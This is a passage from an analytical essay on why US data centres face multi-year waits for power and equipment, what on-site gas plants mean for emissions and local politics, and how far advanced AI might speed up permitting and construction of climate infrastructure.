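Some of the demand in these queues isn't real. James Burke, the chief executive of the power company Vistra, said speculation by developers had inflated the number of requests, especially in Texas (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). Data centre developers, like power plant developers, have reason to apply in several places and build in one.

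A developer who gives up on a grid connection needs its own generating equipment. The most efficient gas plants are combined-cycle plants, which use the hot exhaust from one turbine to make steam for a second. The wait for these turbines has reached seven years in some cases. GE Vernova, the largest American manufacturer, had a backlog of 116 GW in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*).

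Manufacturers are expanding, but cautiously. In late 2025, GE Vernova planned to raise its output to about 20 GW a year by mid-2026 and 24 GW by 2028. Even at the higher rate, it would need almost five years to clear its backlog. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries said in 2025 that it would double its capacity. Cleanview says that the big three turbine makers chose to raise prices rather than greatly increase production, having seen a boom in gas plants collapse in the early 2000s. Their choice is easier to understand given that a turbine factory lasts for decades and nobody knows whether the AI boom will last that long.

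Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, are also scarce. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid. New factories will help, but slowly. Hitachi Energy announced one in Virginia in 2025 and expected to open it in 2028.

Skilled workers take even longer to train. An electrician's apprenticeship in the United States usually lasts four or five years. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, estimated that the construction industry needed about 349,000 extra workers in 2026. The group has an interest in stressing the shortage, but data centres do need unusually large numbers of electricians, and so do solar farms, substations and factories.

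| What a developer needs | Time it can take |
|---|---|
| Grid connection in northern Virginia | up to 7 years |
| Combined-cycle gas turbine | up to 7 years |
| Large transformer | 2½ to 3 years, in mid-2025 |
| Newly trained electrician | 4 to 5 years |

Some companies avoid the wait by ordering equipment before they have a customer. Joulent, a power developer, secured turbines and high-voltage equipment years before it signed up Chevron and Microsoft for a project in west Texas, according to Argus' *Early gas turbine bet key to Chevron-Microsoft deal* (2026). Few solar or steel companies could afford this gamble.

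### Gas plants on site

Developers who can't get combined-cycle turbines have bought many other kinds of generating equipment. Crusoe ordered 29 aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted from jet engines. According to *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026), a second Stargate site, in Shackelford County, Texas, has a permit for 620 gas engines with a total capacity of 2,582 MW. Other developers have chosen fuel cells, ship engines or generators on trucks. These alternatives soon had waiting lists too.

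By October 2026 developers had proposed more than 115 GW of gas plants at American data centres, many of them off the grid, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). That is more than twice California's peak demand. The research firm BloombergNEF counts 165 GW of gas capacity proposed alongside American data centres, but this isn't a forecast of what companies will build, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026).

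Of the 115 GW of capacity that data centre developers had announced, only 4.9 GW was operating and another 15.8 GW was under construction, together 18% of the total. But between June and October, operating capacity nearly doubled and capacity under construction roughly quadrupled, according to Thomas (2026) in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*.

### How much dirtier they are

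Hausfather estimates that most of these developers have chosen engines and turbines whose emissions per unit of electricity are 60 to 80% higher than the grid's. This is partly because these machines waste heat that a combined-cycle plant would use, and partly because nuclear and renewable power supply about 40% of the grid's electricity.

Comparing on-site gas plants with the average grid may overstate their harm at first. A new data centre on the grid adds to demand, and existing gas plants often run more to meet it, so the extra electricity is usually dirtier than average. The comparison becomes fairer over time because the grid can add wind and solar farms while an on-site plant keeps burning gas. Some developers describe their plants as a bridge until a grid connection arrives, but a BloombergNEF analyst quoted by Newsroom America warned that such plants could stay in use for much longer.

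The total effect depends on how many plants get built. A Bloomberg News analysis found that the proposed plants could raise emissions from American power generation by 20%, or by as much as a third if they ran at full capacity all the time, according to Fortune (2026). The industry emitted about 1,485 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, or roughly 0.34 kg per kilowatt-hour. Suppose companies build only the 20.7 GW already operating or under construction, run it at 60% of capacity and emit 70% more than the grid average. The plants would then emit

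20.7 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.6 × 0.57 kg per kWh ≈ 62 million tonnes a year

or about 4% of the industry's emissions. Some 25 million tonnes of that would come from using dirtier power than the grid average, and the rest from the extra demand for electricity.

Nearby residents also breathe the exhaust. Texas has let data centres start hundreds of new pollution sources without public notice or environmental review, according to The Texas Tribune's *Planned Texas data centers could emit significant pollution* (2026). These sites therefore moved quickly partly by skipping the procedures that let neighbours object.

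On-site power can come from a mix of sources rather than gas alone. Patel (2026) reports in *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center* that Google and the energy developer Intersect are pairing a data centre in the Texas Panhandle with more than 1 GW of wind, solar, batteries and gas. Such a mix needs a lot of windy, sunny land, which few sites near big cities have.

### Flexible demand and batteries

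A data centre could also connect sooner if it agreed to use less power when the grid is short of power. Grid operators build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, and have spare capacity the rest of the time. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could supply about 76 GW of new demand if the new users cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, equal to switching off completely for 22 hours a year. The estimate covers power plants but not overloaded local lines, so the real potential is probably smaller.

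AI companies can postpone some work, such as training a model, more easily than they can make a user wait for an answer. In a 2025 test in Phoenix, software from the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 chips by 25% for three hours. The test was very small, since the data centre in Abilene has hundreds of thousands of chips, but it suggests that brief cuts are technically possible.

Batteries can cover the same hours without slowing the computers. Running 100 MW of computers for four hours takes 400 megawatt-hours. At the 2026 average of $89 per kilowatt-hour, the battery packs would cost about $36 million. At Abilene's cost of $31.2 billion for 824 MW, a 100 MW data centre costs about $3.8 billion. Even if the installed battery system cost four times as much as the packs, it would add less than 4% to the cost of the data centre.

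If batteries are this affordable, cost can't be the main reason that flexible connections are still uncommon. Gillett blames connection rules that give little credit to users willing to supply their own power for short periods. Batteries can't replace a grid connection, though, because they run down in hours and a shortage can last for days.

### The vote of November 2026

CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states on 3 November 2026, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against data centres in 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists 27 measures against data centres that passed, including five full bans and 12 partial ones, and 13 measures in favour of data centres that failed. In the remaining measure, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a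 new review requirement.

The 40 measures were not a random sample of American opinion. Twenty-one were in Ohio, nine had no legal force, and measures usually reach the ballot where people already care about the subject. But in a poll the month before, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Voters worried about electricity, water, land and noise, and the promise of jobs and tax revenue did not persuade them.

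The elections for governor could matter more. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) finds that nine states, with a combined 159 GW of planned data centres, now have a governor or governor-elect who supports a pause or has already imposed one. State officials also issue the air permits for on-site gas plants, so developers who build their own plants instead of using the grid still need state approval.

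The 41% is a poor guide to how much will be delayed, because it includes projects that nobody would have built anyway. In *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), Rystad Energy expects developers to complete 121 GW of the 300 GW announced for 2027–2030, and estimates that a new pause in Texas until September 2027 would delay only about 3 GW. Most of the winning candidates wanted data centres to pay their own grid costs, which the federal permitting law signed in December also requires.

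Developers also hurried to get approvals first. Texas's outgoing Republican governor had paused permits, but the state resumed issuing them on 17 November and approved about 5 GW of on-site gas plants within days. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, said she couldn't stop projects that already had permits.

### What money and urgency changed

The data centre boom shows that some long delays are avoidable. Crusoe built a 360 MW power plant in 13 months without any new invention, and Texas approved it in less than a week. People who blame slow institutions for the state of the grid can reasonably ask why a wind farm should wait five years to connect.

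Data centre developers get power quickly partly by paying for a place ahead of other customers. When a developer outbids a utility for a turbine, the data centre opens sooner, but the utility waits longer because the factory makes no more turbines than before. High prices encourage manufacturers to expand, but new factories take years to build. The speed of one rich buyer is therefore weak evidence of how fast a whole country could build.

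The money also went largely to whatever was quickest, usually gas, and it didn't win local consent. Developers lost the votes almost everywhere, despite having strong reasons to avoid defeat. Better payments to neighbours or quieter equipment might have changed some minds, so the votes don't prove that no offer would have worked.

Anger at data centres may also harm clean energy projects. Haq (2026), in *Clean energy’s role in the AI transformation*, reports that a growing number of communities oppose solar farms, wind farms and power lines because they expect the electricity to go to data centres. Haq heads CleanEcon, which campaigns for clean energy and so has little reason to exaggerate opposition to it.

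Most climate projects couldn't copy Stargate. An AI company can accept expensive electricity because its chips cost far more than its power plant, but a solar farm has to sell electricity at a competitive price and usually needs the grid to deliver it. Abilene's most useful feature for a solar farm would be its substation, which was ready before the customer arrived.

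## How much advanced AI could speed up the whole process

Data centre developers had more money than almost any other builders, yet many still faced years-long waits for turbines, transformers and grid connections. Writers on advanced AI disagree about whether it would shorten such waits. Some expect AI to find ways around most obstacles, while others expect organisations and laws to limit the pace of change however capable AI becomes. A few expect robots run by AI to make the scarce equipment.

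### Limits that AI might work around

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote about the limits of very capable AI in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from 2024. Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Extra pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes, and extra intelligence likewise helps little when something else is scarce. Amodei lists five things that could be:

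- Time, because experiments, hardware and communication with people only go so fast.
- Data, which even a brilliant physicist can't do without.
- Predictability, because some systems are too chaotic for anyone to forecast.
- Permission and cooperation from people, including laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
- Whatever the laws of physics rule out.

Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back a great deal at first and less later, as AI finds ways around them. In medicine, for example, AI might develop laboratory tests that replace animal experiments, or help create places where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy. AI will never get around some limits, such as physical laws.

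Amodei expects AI to improve carbon removal, clean energy and lab-grown meat so much that many objections to cutting emissions will no longer apply. People have adopted clean technology without agreeing on climate policy before, as Pakistani households did when they bought solar panels. Dugoua and Moscona also describe technology and politics as influencing each other. But even if power lines become cheaper, developers will still need the right to run them across other people's land.

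Amodei also observes that people usually adopt new technology when the choice is their own, and that the technologies that are seriously held back, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective decisions. Power lines and subways depend on them too, so Amodei has least reason to be optimistic about much of climate infrastructure.

In an early 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei predicted that AI would spread faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". Covid vaccines took a year and a half to reach the public, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio after 50 years of vaccination. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from 2026, Amodei worries that regulators designed for slower innovation will hold up advances in energy, materials and medicine. This could happen in nuclear licensing. If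 AI helped ten companies finish reactor applications at once, the nuclear regulator, which has lost about 500 staff, would need its own AI to review them.

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* explains that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation. Amodei's call for slower progress is more credible because he sells AI and has a reason to praise its benefits.

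*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that legal and institutional constraints would slow progress more than Amodei thinks. A commenter on the LessWrong page *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* made the opposite objection, that the essay is too cautious because AI wouldn't stop at slightly above the best human level. For climate infrastructure, the blog's objection seems stronger, because a much smarter AI would design a better reactor, but it isn't obvious that a county would lift its ban on solar farms any sooner.

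### Organisations as the speed limit

The best-known case for slower change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean something like electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argue that the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption and diffusion are separate stages, each with its own speed limit.

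This argument applies twice to climate projects. AI first has to spread through grid operators, utilities and permitting agencies, which then have to use it to get power plants built faster. MISO automated one phase of its grid studies long before developers saw reliably shorter waits.

Slow adoption can also slow the improvement of AI itself. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did for decades. For example, an AI that plans subway stations can't learn much from its mistakes until somebody builds its designs.

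RMI's *The Diffusion Problem* gives examples from energy. Satellites can now find methane leaks at individual oil and gas sites. Natural gas is 70–90% methane, so a company with a leak loses its own product, yet companies still let large amounts escape. Many utilities could also forecast electricity demand better than they do. But the people who run the forecasts don't decide what to build, regulators in many states don't reward accuracy, and buying new software can take five to seven years.

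The essay draws on its author's work on Microsoft's $50 million programme to supply AI to environmental groups. The programme helped a conservation group improve the resolution of its maps from 30 metres to one metre. The maps worked, but nobody had settled how six state governments and dozens of federal agencies would use them.

These are examples rather than a count, and RMI's own work is helping institutions to change. The methane case may also be less puzzling than it looks, because the escaping gas isn't always worth enough to pay for repairs. Still, the examples fit what happened with grid studies and environmental reviews.

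Both sides have adjusted their positions as AI has improved. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example because AI starts to improve itself. Two months later Amodei wrote that this was starting to happen. But Narayanan had also argued that no single laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. By the same reasoning, no single milestone would suddenly speed up permitting or the construction of power lines. A reply on LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, says that AI's gradual effects so far don't show that it resembles earlier technologies. This is fair, because a slow start is compatible with either view.

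In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) criticise people who stop thinking once they have named a bottleneck. If clinical trials hold up new drugs, they say, the next question is how to make trials faster. They also accuse many AI chief executives of ignoring such obstacles, linking to Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example. That is unfair to Amodei, who lists human constraints among the main limits. Their disagreement with him is mostly about how quickly AI can weaken obstacles that both sides recognise.

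### Robots that build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, argue that the physical economy could also speed up enormously, in three stages.

1. AI directs human workers. Better instructions, planning and management raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers. Robot factories build more robots and more factories, and with today's physical technology the whole system could double about once a year.
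3. Microscopic machines replace the robots and copy themselves within days or weeks.

If output doubles every year, it grows 1,024-fold in ten years. Robots could then make the turbines and transformers that are in short supply and do the work of electricians where there are too few. If the argument is right, most of the shortages that delayed data centres would be temporary.

The first stage is the easiest to believe, at least in part. For example, the American nuclear workers who lost 75% of their hours could have produced up to four times as much with better coordination, even without robots. The second stage needs robots that can do nearly every job in a supply chain, including mining and repairs, but today's construction robots do only a few narrow jobs.

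Even with robots, the turbine makers would still fear that demand will collapse. They would fear it less if robots made factories much cheaper, because an unused factory would then be a smaller loss.

Growth on this scale could be very bad for the climate if clean technology didn't keep up. If output rose tenfold, emissions per unit of output would have to fall by 90% just to keep total emissions flat. Robot factories would also need land, water and permission, like any other factory. Some governments would surely grant permission quickly for economic or military reasons, as Texas did for gas plants, but voters can turn against that kind of growth.

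### What happens when one input becomes unlimited

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, has studied the effect of AI with several co-authors using weak-link models, in which the scarcest of several necessary inputs holds back total output. A common form is

Y = (a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ + … + aₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, each x is the amount of an input, and each a is a weight showing how much that input matters. The weights add up to 1. ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace another, and a negative ρ means that the inputs are poor substitutes for each other.

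Take two equally important inputs, thinking and physical work, and set ρ at −1. The formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5/x₁ + 0.5/x₂)

With one unit of each input, output is 1. Ten units of thinking raise it to 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.82. Unlimited thinking makes the first term zero but only doubles output to 2, because the other input hasn't changed.

At ρ = −1, this formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a project whose stages follow one another. The weights are the stages' shares of the original time, and the inputs are how many times faster each stage becomes. The weak-link model of an economy therefore also applies to a single developer who can't build before getting a permit, because faster construction doesn't shorten the wait for the permit.

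The result depends heavily on ρ. With two equal inputs, making one of them infinite multiplies output by 2^(−1/ρ).

| ρ | Output when one of two inputs becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| −3 | 1.26 times as much |
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −0.25 | 16 times |
| 0 or above | no limit |

Nobody knows the right value of ρ for thinking and physical work when thinking is nearly free, and it probably differs between tasks and changes over time. When a simulation replaces drilling a test well, for example, thinking has replaced some physical work, and ρ has in effect moved closer to zero. This is one way to express Amodei's idea that AI finds ways around its limits.

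The model also assumes that AI supplies only one of the inputs. In the industrial explosion argument, AI supplies both, because it also runs the robots. If both inputs grow tenfold, output grows tenfold, whatever the value of ρ. But if permission to build is a third, equally important input and doesn't grow, then at ρ = −1 output rises only threefold, even with unlimited thinking and physical work.

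*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, fits a more detailed weak-link model to American economic history. In its forecasts, automation speeds up growth, but slowly. Output is 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would be without the acceleration. These forecasts depend on the past pace of automation being a good guide to the future. If AI takes over tasks much faster than earlier machines did, fewer weak links will remain.

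### Estimates of AI's effect on emissions

Two estimates published in 2025 are for 2035. *Green and intelligent*, by Nicholas Stern, Mattia Romani and colleagues, covers three sectors. The IEA's *Energy and AI* covers the energy system more broadly, but counts only existing AI applications, not any breakthroughs that AI might help to make.

| | Stern, Romani and colleagues | IEA |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in yearly emissions by 2035 | 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes | about 1.4 billion tonnes |
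| What the cut covers | Power, meat and dairy, and cars | Existing AI applications in energy use |
| Data centre emissions in 2035 | 0.4–1.6 billion tonnes | 0.3–0.5 billion tonnes |
| Savings left after subtracting them | 1.6–5.0 billion tonnes | 0.9–1.1 billion tonnes |

Stern and colleagues count all greenhouse gases, while the IEA counts only carbon dioxide. In both studies, AI prevents more emissions than it produces. The IEA's estimated saving, before subtracting emissions from data centres, equals nearly 4% of the world's energy-related emissions in 2024, which is useful but far too little to solve the problem.

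Stern and colleagues expect savings of about 1.8 billion tonnes from power, 0.5–0.6 billion from cars and 0.9–3.0 billion from meat and dairy. More than half of the higher estimate therefore depends on people eating less meat and dairy because AI has helped companies develop better substitutes. This could happen without permits or power lines, but people would have to change their diets substantially within ten years.

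Both studies mostly assume that the barriers to adoption will be overcome. Stern and colleagues calculate what AI could do if people put it to use, and say that governments must actively help make this happen. The IEA calls its scenario widespread adoption, but warns that nothing currently under way would ensure it. The barriers it lists are poor access to data, missing digital infrastructure and skills, regulation, security concerns and social resistance. The IEA says the total effect could be marginal if these persist. It also warns that some savings could be cancelled out, for example if driverless cars draw people away from public transport.

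The 1.4 billion tonnes is therefore a rough upper limit on what 2025's tools could achieve, and is little guide to what they will achieve. The limit could be too low for much more capable AI, because better tools might do more and cheaper technology might overcome some of the resistance.

The electricity and money needed for data centres have grown since then. In 2025 the IEA expected data centres to use just under 3% of the world's electricity in 2030. Heatmap's *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026), by the investor Andrew Beebe, puts the figure at 3–5%. Four large technology companies expected to spend $745 billion on data centres in 2026, up from about $420 billion the year before. Beebe still thinks the benefits justify the energy use, and points to projects such as a 17-week Google trial on 2,400 transatlantic flights that tested ways to avoid contrails, the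 heat-trapping ice clouds that form behind aircraft.

Whether Beebe is right depends on the timing of emissions and savings as well as their totals. Data centres that run on gas emit carbon dioxide immediately, while most of the savings arrive only after utilities, factories and drivers change what they do. Haq suspects that fossil fuel companies are already using AI to find new reserves, which would offset some of the savings.

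### SunZia with AI at each stage

The SunZia power line shows how much AI might speed up a real project. Its developers took about 17 years to reach construction and expected to finish about three years later, in 2026.

Splitting these years by type of work takes some guessing. The two federal reviews lasted seven years. Suppose searching, drafting and sorting comments took about 2½ of those years, the same share as in the earlier example of a typical review, and technical studies took another 2½, leaving two for public comment, field seasons and consultation. Suppose too that all the time the developers spent planning and reworking the route counts as design. This is generous to AI, since they also spent some of that time looking for customers and money.

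The next table makes one type of work after another ten times faster.

| Type of work | Years it took | Years with AI | Project total after this change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | 2.5 | 0.25 | 17.8 |
| Studies and design | 7.5 | 0.75 | 11.0 |
| Construction, by robots | 3 | 0.3 | 8.3 |
| Public comment, field seasons and consultation | 2 | 2 | 8.3 |
| Dispute with the military and decisions by two states | 5 | 5 | 8.3 |

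Faster paperwork alone makes the project only 1.13 times as fast. Speeding up studies and design as well raises this to 1.8. Adding robots for construction raises it to 2.4, but they would have to build a 550-mile line in under four months, which no robot today could do, and factories would have to deliver the equipment just as quickly. If all three types of work took no time, the project would still take seven years.

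If the developers had started with a route that the military and both states accepted within a year, the line would have taken 11½ years without AI: three years of planning, four for a single federal review, one for the states, half a year of preparation and three years of construction. That would have saved almost the same amount of time as speeding up paperwork, studies and design tenfold. With AI and robots as well, the line would have taken about three years.

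The value of AI on a project like this therefore depends mostly on whether it can prevent or settle disputes. Haq suggests using AI to flag conflicts over a site early. A tool like that might have spotted the missile range before the developers committed to their first route. It could also have compared thousands of alternatives, though everyone may not have agreed on any of them.

### Lack of skill and real disagreement

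Beyond paperwork, advanced AI could be very good at explaining projects, negotiating deals and designing fair procedures, which officials and developers often do poorly. If institutions are slow because the people in them lack time and expertise, AI would address the cause of the delay directly.

Some delays that look political are due to a lack of skill. New Mexico's regulators rejected SunZia partly because the application lacked detail about the route. Haq describes permitting offices as understaffed and overwhelmed, and AI could help them check an application on the day it arrives. It could also give a small county engineering advice that only developers can afford now. Making governments more capable is probably the most realistic way for AI to speed up institutions.

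There are limits to how much advanced AI could speed up the process. *AI as Social Technology* (Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) warns in its subtitle that very capable AI doesn't promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". An official's signature counts because the law gives that office authority and somebody can hold its occupant to account, and an AI doesn't gain that authority by writing a better analysis.

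Better designs for institutions aren't especially scarce either. Italy's reference prices for construction work and Texas's rules for connecting power plants have existed for years, but most American agencies haven't copied them. AI could adapt such rules to local law and predict their effects, but someone would still have to adopt them, often over the objections of people who benefit from the old ones.

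Small improvements in negotiation with landowners could save years. If a line needs the voluntary agreement of 500 landowners, and each independently has a 99% chance of saying yes, the chance that all of them agree is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If AI helps the developer explain the project better and tailor each offer, and the chance per landowner rises to 99.9%, the chance that all agree rises to about 61%. In practice, developers can often route around one refusal or ask a court to force a sale, so they don't always need every landowner to agree.

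There is some evidence that AI can help people find common ground. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that people discussing divisive British political questions preferred AI-written group statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The groups were also less divided afterwards. But the participants had nothing at stake, and a family that expects a row of towers beside its house may not respond the same way to a well-written statement.

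Opponents can also use AI to persuade people, so whether better persuasion speeds up building depends on who has the better case and who uses the tools more. Judging by the 2026 votes on data centres, developers can't assume they would win.

Bargaining has a different limit, because the parties have an incentive to misstate what they would gain or lose. Suppose a line is worth $1 billion to the states at either end and does $100 million of harm to the state in the middle. Any payment to the middle state between those amounts would leave all three better off. AI could estimate the benefits and draft the contract, but the middle state has reason to claim $800 million in harm, and the others have reason to understate the line's value to them.

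The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary procedure can guarantee a deal whenever one would help both sides, if each side keeps its valuation private and neither can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. Outside money, such as a federal subsidy, could remove this limit. A cleverer mediator would still face it, but AI could help by measuring the real harm from public data, which would leave each side with less private information.

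Other delays come from disagreement about whether projects should be built. The federal government stopped approved offshore wind farms because it opposed them, and many counties ban solar farms because residents want to keep their view. Better information may change some minds, but it may also show residents more precisely what they would lose.

### What is lost when governments skip consent

A government with AI and robots could build very quickly if it ignored objections. Amodei opposes coercing individuals who refuse the benefits of AI, and wrote in September 2026 that society must have a say in how the technology is used. But in a climate emergency, or a race with another country, leaders might well decide they can't wait to resolve objections.

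Consultation has practical uses that a fast government would lose. Residents know things that a model may lack data on, such as where a field floods or which road the school bus takes. People who object also catch bad plans before construction makes them permanent. The builders of the early interstates faced few such checks and destroyed many city neighbourhoods. Faster construction would make these mistakes more common, because a builder could finish the road before anybody had time to point out the problem.

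Kapoor and Narayanan raised a related concern in May 2026, in an essay in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that emergency restrictions on AI companies bypass the normal processes that exist to keep limits on liberty under democratic control. The normal processes for taking land serve the same purpose. People who never had a say in a decision have less reason to accept it than if they had lost a vote and could try again at the next election, and they may turn against later projects too.

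However, present procedures measure consent poorly. They give the most power to people who can afford lawyers or attend meetings on weekday evenings. Those who would benefit from a line, such as customers in another state, are usually absent, as are the people whom climate change will harm. A rule that lets one well-organised group block a project for ten years doesn't necessarily protect the majority. Governments can therefore set deadlines and limit repeated lawsuits without giving up on consent, as long as the people affected have a real chance to change the plan.

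AI could also help developers pay for local agreement. Haq concludes from local fights over clean energy that projects stall when communities bear the burdens and don't share the benefits. SunZia and its wind farms raised $11 billion. If AI and robots cut the cost of such a project by 10%, the developer could offer $2 million for every mile of line and be no worse off. Many landowners and county governments would find that hard to refuse. Such an offer might have made no difference in the San Pedro Valley, where the tribes sued to protect historic and sacred places that money can't replace.
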